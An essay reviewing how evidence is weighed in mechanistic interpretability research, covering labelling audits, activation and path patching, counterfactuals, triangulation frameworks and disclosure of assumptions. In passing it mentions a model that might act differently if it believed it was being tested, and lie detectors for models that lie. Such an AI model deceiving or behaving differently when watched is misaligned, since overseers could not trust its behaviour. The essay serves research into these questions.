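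Language models assigned most of the labels. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set with human oversight, and seven models, including Opus 4.5, then relabelled every claim from fixed instructions. Their estimates of the share of overstated claims ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and Opus 4.5's estimate when relabelling was 41.9%. This range is wider than the confidence interval, so the choice of labeller adds more uncertainty than the choice of papers. Agreement on which rung each claim's wording belonged to fell short of the threshold Joshi and colleagues set in advance.

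The labels also depend on a disputed convention. The audit's instructions place "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but a checklist for researchers in the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. A researcher who trains a probe and writes "encodes" therefore overclaims by two rungs under the instructions but not under the checklist.

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. One paper they used to calibrate the labels was worded too strongly, but several groups had independently replicated its findings. The audit also can't show that findings from higher rungs hold up better. The labellers recorded evidence of replication, but Joshi and colleagues report no comparison of how often later studies replicated claims from each rung.

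### Access to internals and causal evidence

The five tiers run roughly from least to most access to the model, from reading its outputs to changing single connections. Sorting the same methods by rung gives a different order, because Joshi and colleagues count a controlled change to the prompt as an intervention.

| Evidence | What the researcher needs to reach | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Inputs and outputs | Association |
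| Minimal pair of prompts | Inputs and outputs | Intervention on the input |
| Attention map, logit lens or probe | Activations, to read | Association |
| Activation patching | Activations, to read and change | Intervention on an activation |
| Path patching | Activations, to read and change | Intervention on a connection |

A minimal pair sits on a higher rung than a probe, even though the probe requires far more access to the model. This doesn't make minimal pairs better evidence in general, because the ladder compares questions about the same variables. Minimal pairs concern the text and probes concern a layer's activations, so neither result can replace the other.

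The argument for internal access is that two systems can behave identically and still work differently. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs two systems with the same function that behave identically at the moment of response, but that a single internal recording can tell apart. Internal evidence therefore has a clear advantage, provided the researcher records in the right place. Each equivalence in the paper holds only for a particular delay or recording, and a different recording or an intervention breaks it. A researcher who picks an uninformative recording may learn no more than one who sees only the outputs.

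Certainty about mechanisms also takes many resources, most of which go to the hardest cases. The paper estimates that, across a population of models, the share of claims left unresolved is inversely proportional to the square root of the experimental budget. Halving that share would take four times the budget, and cutting it to a tenth would take a hundred times the budget.

For someone auditing a model, the relevant comparison is between internal evidence and the best available method that doesn't use it. Garg's text baselines make this kind of comparison. If the text alone accounts for most of a probe's success, access to activations has added little to detecting the property, though it might still add to an explanation. The comparison is fair only if both sides otherwise have the same information. An auditor who can read the weights and also search the training data might succeed because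 of the data.

### Why one intervention is not as good as another

The ladder puts all interventions on the same rung, but they can differ greatly in what they establish. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Ablating a head may show that it affects the answer without showing whether it copies a name, marks a position or keeps the residual stream in a range that later layers can handle.

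One warning comes from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but permanently damaging the same region causes only a temporary deficit. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shock that sudden silencing gives to other circuits. A researcher who had done only the first experiment might have concluded that the region was essential for song.

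In a second case, two interventions together support a conclusion that neither could support alone. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Together, these results suggest that each side can maintain the plan and restore it to the other. Silencing only one side could have suggested that it was unimportant, much as knocking out GPT-2's name movers seemed to do.

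Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component is supposed to perform and deriving predictions that a rival account would not make. For example, a prediction might specify which later quantity should change and which should stay the same. By this standard, an activation patch that tests a sharp prediction can be better evidence than a path patch that only finds a large effect.

Hu and colleagues also question whether finer resolution is always better. Earlier studies found that the algorithm a circuit carries out could stay fairly stable across training and model size while the components responsible for it changed. A claim about the algorithm would then remain true for longer than a claim about head 9.6. Path patching describes one network in more detail, but those details may be the least likely to apply to the next network. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the choice between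 neurons, heads and larger structures as a hypothesis to revisit, and propose a cycle of questions instead of a fixed sequence of methods.

### Counterfactuals in a network that can be rerun

Joshi and colleagues place ordinary activation patching on the second rung, below counterfactuals. The difference matters when opposite effects offset each other in an average. Suppose a model receives two types of prompt equally often, and a researcher can set one activation to 0 or 1.

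| Prompt | Activation set to 0 | Activation set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | Refuses | Complies |
| Type B | Complies | Refuses |

The model refuses half of the prompts whichever value the researcher gives the activation, so the activation's average effect on refusal is zero, even though changing it changes the outcome on every prompt. In a drug trial, the same averages would make the drug look useless, but a researcher with a neural network can run every prompt with both values.

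Joshi and colleagues argue that patching does not answer counterfactual questions. In Pearl's procedure for answering such questions, one first infers from the observed case which background factors produced it, then changes the variable of interest, and finally works out the result with those background factors held fixed. They say that patching carries out only the middle step and lacks the structural model that the other two require. In their view, most counterfactual claims in interpretability are interventional claims in counterfactual wording.

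This seems too strict for questions about a single activation. In a deterministic network, the weights and the prompt determine every activation, so there are no hidden background factors to infer, and the network itself can serve as the structural model. If the model picks its words at random, the researcher can save the random numbers and reuse them. Rerunning the prompt with one activation changed then gives the output the model would have produced if that activation had been different.

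Joshi and colleagues do not consistently apply their own boundary between interventional and counterfactual questions. Their list of counterfactual questions includes whether one exact output would have changed if a layer's activations had been different, with analyses in the style of causal scrubbing as an example. They classify interchange interventions as counterfactual in their checklist but as interventional elsewhere in the paper. They also leave open when activation patching in a transformer coincides with a true counterfactual.

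Their caution is more justified when the question concerns a concept, such as whether a model would have refused a request if it had not believed it was being tested. No single number in the network is labelled as that belief, so a researcher has to decide which activations represent it, what values they would have had without it, and what else should stay the same. Even for the name movers, the answer depends on whether the backup heads can respond to the knockout or are held at their original outputs. Rerunning the network gives an exact answer to either version, but the researcher has to choose the version that matches the question.

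### Agreement between different methods

Another way to judge evidence is to check whether methods with different weaknesses agree. If two methods are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. If they share the flaw behind their errors, both could be wrong 20% of the time, in which case the second method adds nothing.

The website Mechanistic Validity presents a framework in which no single high score validates a circuit, and a claim is only as strong as its least supported aspect. The site names no author or institution, so readers can judge it only by the arguments it gives. Its *Verdicts* page defines five levels, each of which includes the requirements of the one before.

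| Verdict | Main additional requirement |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise claim that could turn out false, and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism changes the behaviour more than removing random parts of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, and removing it affects this behaviour much more than others |
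| Triangulated | At least two methods with different assumptions find the same mechanism, which also appears on new prompts or in a model of another size |
| Validated | Researchers know what every component does and have confirmed a new numerical prediction, within a stated scope |

Two further verdicts sit outside the sequence, one for claims that the evidence contradicts and one for claims that it can't distinguish from rival claims. The site suggests induction heads as the strongest candidate for "triangulated". It reserves "validated" for results such as the explanation of how a toy transformer does modular addition.

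The independence rule affects the top of the ranking. Mechanistic Validity does not count activation patching and path patching as independent, because path patching is a refinement of activation patching. It also does not count zero ablation and mean ablation as independent, but patching and an analysis of the weights would count. A path patch that confirms an activation patch therefore helps trace the route, but it does little to guard against a wrong assumption that both methods share.

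The framework keeps one part of the causal ranking, although it is described as favouring no method. A claim cannot rise above the lowest level, "proposed", without evidence that removing the mechanism changes the behaviour, even if ten probes agree. Agreement is therefore an additional requirement for causal evidence in this framework, and it is compatible with the preference for interventions.

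Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the Mary and John circuit as "causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported". Its most useful criticism is that the original work did not test whether ablating the 26 heads also damages other abilities, such as subject-verb agreement. If it does, the heads may process grammar or names in general rather than perform a function specific to this task.

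Other parts of the assessment contain errors. It describes 87% as the fall in logit difference when the circuit is removed, but 87% is the share that the circuit retains when everything else is ablated. It also says that the link from the duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads was inferred from layer order, although Wang and colleagues found it by patching connections into the S-inhibition heads. The overall verdict may still be reasonable, but a reader would need to check the individual entries.

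Even different methods can miss the same error if they use the same data. In the standard prompts about Mary and John, the repeated name is also the last one mentioned, so a probe for the repeated name and an intervention that swaps it could agree perfectly even if the model was tracking whichever name came last.

Bugaud combines kinds of evidence differently in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. Under this framework, researchers derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and check it blind on models they haven't studied. They then intervene at a range of strengths, with controls, and finally test whether the claim holds on unfamiliar data. Registering the prediction early guards against researchers trying many analyses and reporting only the ones that happen to agree, which requiring agreement alone doesn't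 prevent.

### Success on practical tasks

Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability should be judged by what it achieves. As Joshi and colleagues describe the proposal, researchers should choose test tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, such as safer models, and measure progress by results on those tasks.

Past results with internal measures give this view considerable support. Automatic labels scored about as well on untrained transformers as on trained ones, flexible alignment maps reached 100% on models that could not do the task, and a circuit's faithfulness changed with the type of ablation. Each of these scores measures an explanation against a standard that researchers built themselves, whereas a practical task supplies an outside standard. For example, researchers can check whether a method finds faults planted in models and compare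 it directly with methods that need fewer resources. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability has had practical successes, including steering vectors that induce refusal and concepts extracted from a chess program that helped grandmasters improve.

They reply that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and cases where probes built on sparse autoencoder features fail on new kinds of data. They argue that such failures are predictable when the training data could not determine which features should carry over.

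The risk described in the reply is real. A lie detector, for example, may have learned only to recognise the instruction to lie. But the natural remedy is a better practical test, using lies that nobody requested, which a supporter of Nanda's view would also recommend. Causal theory could help researchers choose which variations to test before something goes wrong, but Joshi and colleagues have not yet shown that it does so reliably. They accept that extensive robustness testing partly solves the problem, and leave it to future work to check whether their framework can predict failures in advance.

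The two standards also suit different claims. Practical results are enough to judge a lie detector, but a company would need causal evidence to claim that removing the direction the detector reads would stop the model from lying. Joshi and colleagues praise a 2026 study of probes for Google's Gemini models, by Kramár and colleagues, because it keeps to practical claims. Kramár and colleagues report where the probes failed to generalise and that a deployment succeeded, but make no claims about what the model represents.

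### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, care less about which method researchers choose than about whether they state its assumptions. They distinguish validation from identification. In validation, researchers report what changed when they intervened, such as a fall in the logit difference. In identification, they explain why that change supports the proposed mechanism over another.

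Every method needs such reasons. Someone who patches a component assumes that the patch does not activate a dormant route, and someone who labels features from a sparse autoencoder assumes that the model works with those features. The second assumption is in doubt because, when researchers trained autoencoders of two sizes on the same model, about a third of the features in the larger one were missing from the smaller one. Earlier work that depended on this assumption did not state it, so readers were not warned which conclusions such a finding would put in doubt.

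Lin and Liu take their model from econometrics, where researchers still argue about causes but are expected to say what their conclusions depend on. They ask for five things:

- a statement in the abstract of whether the claim is causal;
- the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause;
- a numbered list of assumptions;
- a test of each core assumption, or a statement of what would count against it;
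- an account of how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu audited two sets of papers. In the first, one person coded ten well-known papers chosen to cover several methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part, and none included what Lin and Liu counted as a full test that could have refuted the causal claim. Five used a validation score as causal support without separating the two ideas, and three more did so in part. The other two were about how such scores can mislead.

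In the second audit, two human coders saw only the titles, abstracts and basic publication details of 30 papers. Again, no paper had a dedicated section on assumptions, but this is almost worthless as evidence because an abstract would not normally reveal one. Under a strict rule for settling disagreements, 19 papers substituted validation for identification, and under a looser rule, 26 did. Lin and Liu say this pattern deserves moderate confidence, but they do not offer it as an estimate for the whole field.

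The proposal makes sense even without precise figures. Disclosure would also make conflicting studies, like those Lan and colleagues describe, easier to compare. The proposal's main weakness is that a list of assumptions can become a formality. Lin and Liu recognise this and want reviewers to distinguish serious tests from standard phrases.

Their treatment of the Mary and John circuit shows how hard that distinction can be to draw. They say Wang and colleagues should have stated and tested the assumption that the circuit contains all the routes involved, and they record no test that could have refuted the claim. But Wang and colleagues did test completeness, and they published the large gaps they found. They never called completeness an identification assumption, so a reviewer looking for that label would have missed the most serious evidence against the circuit.
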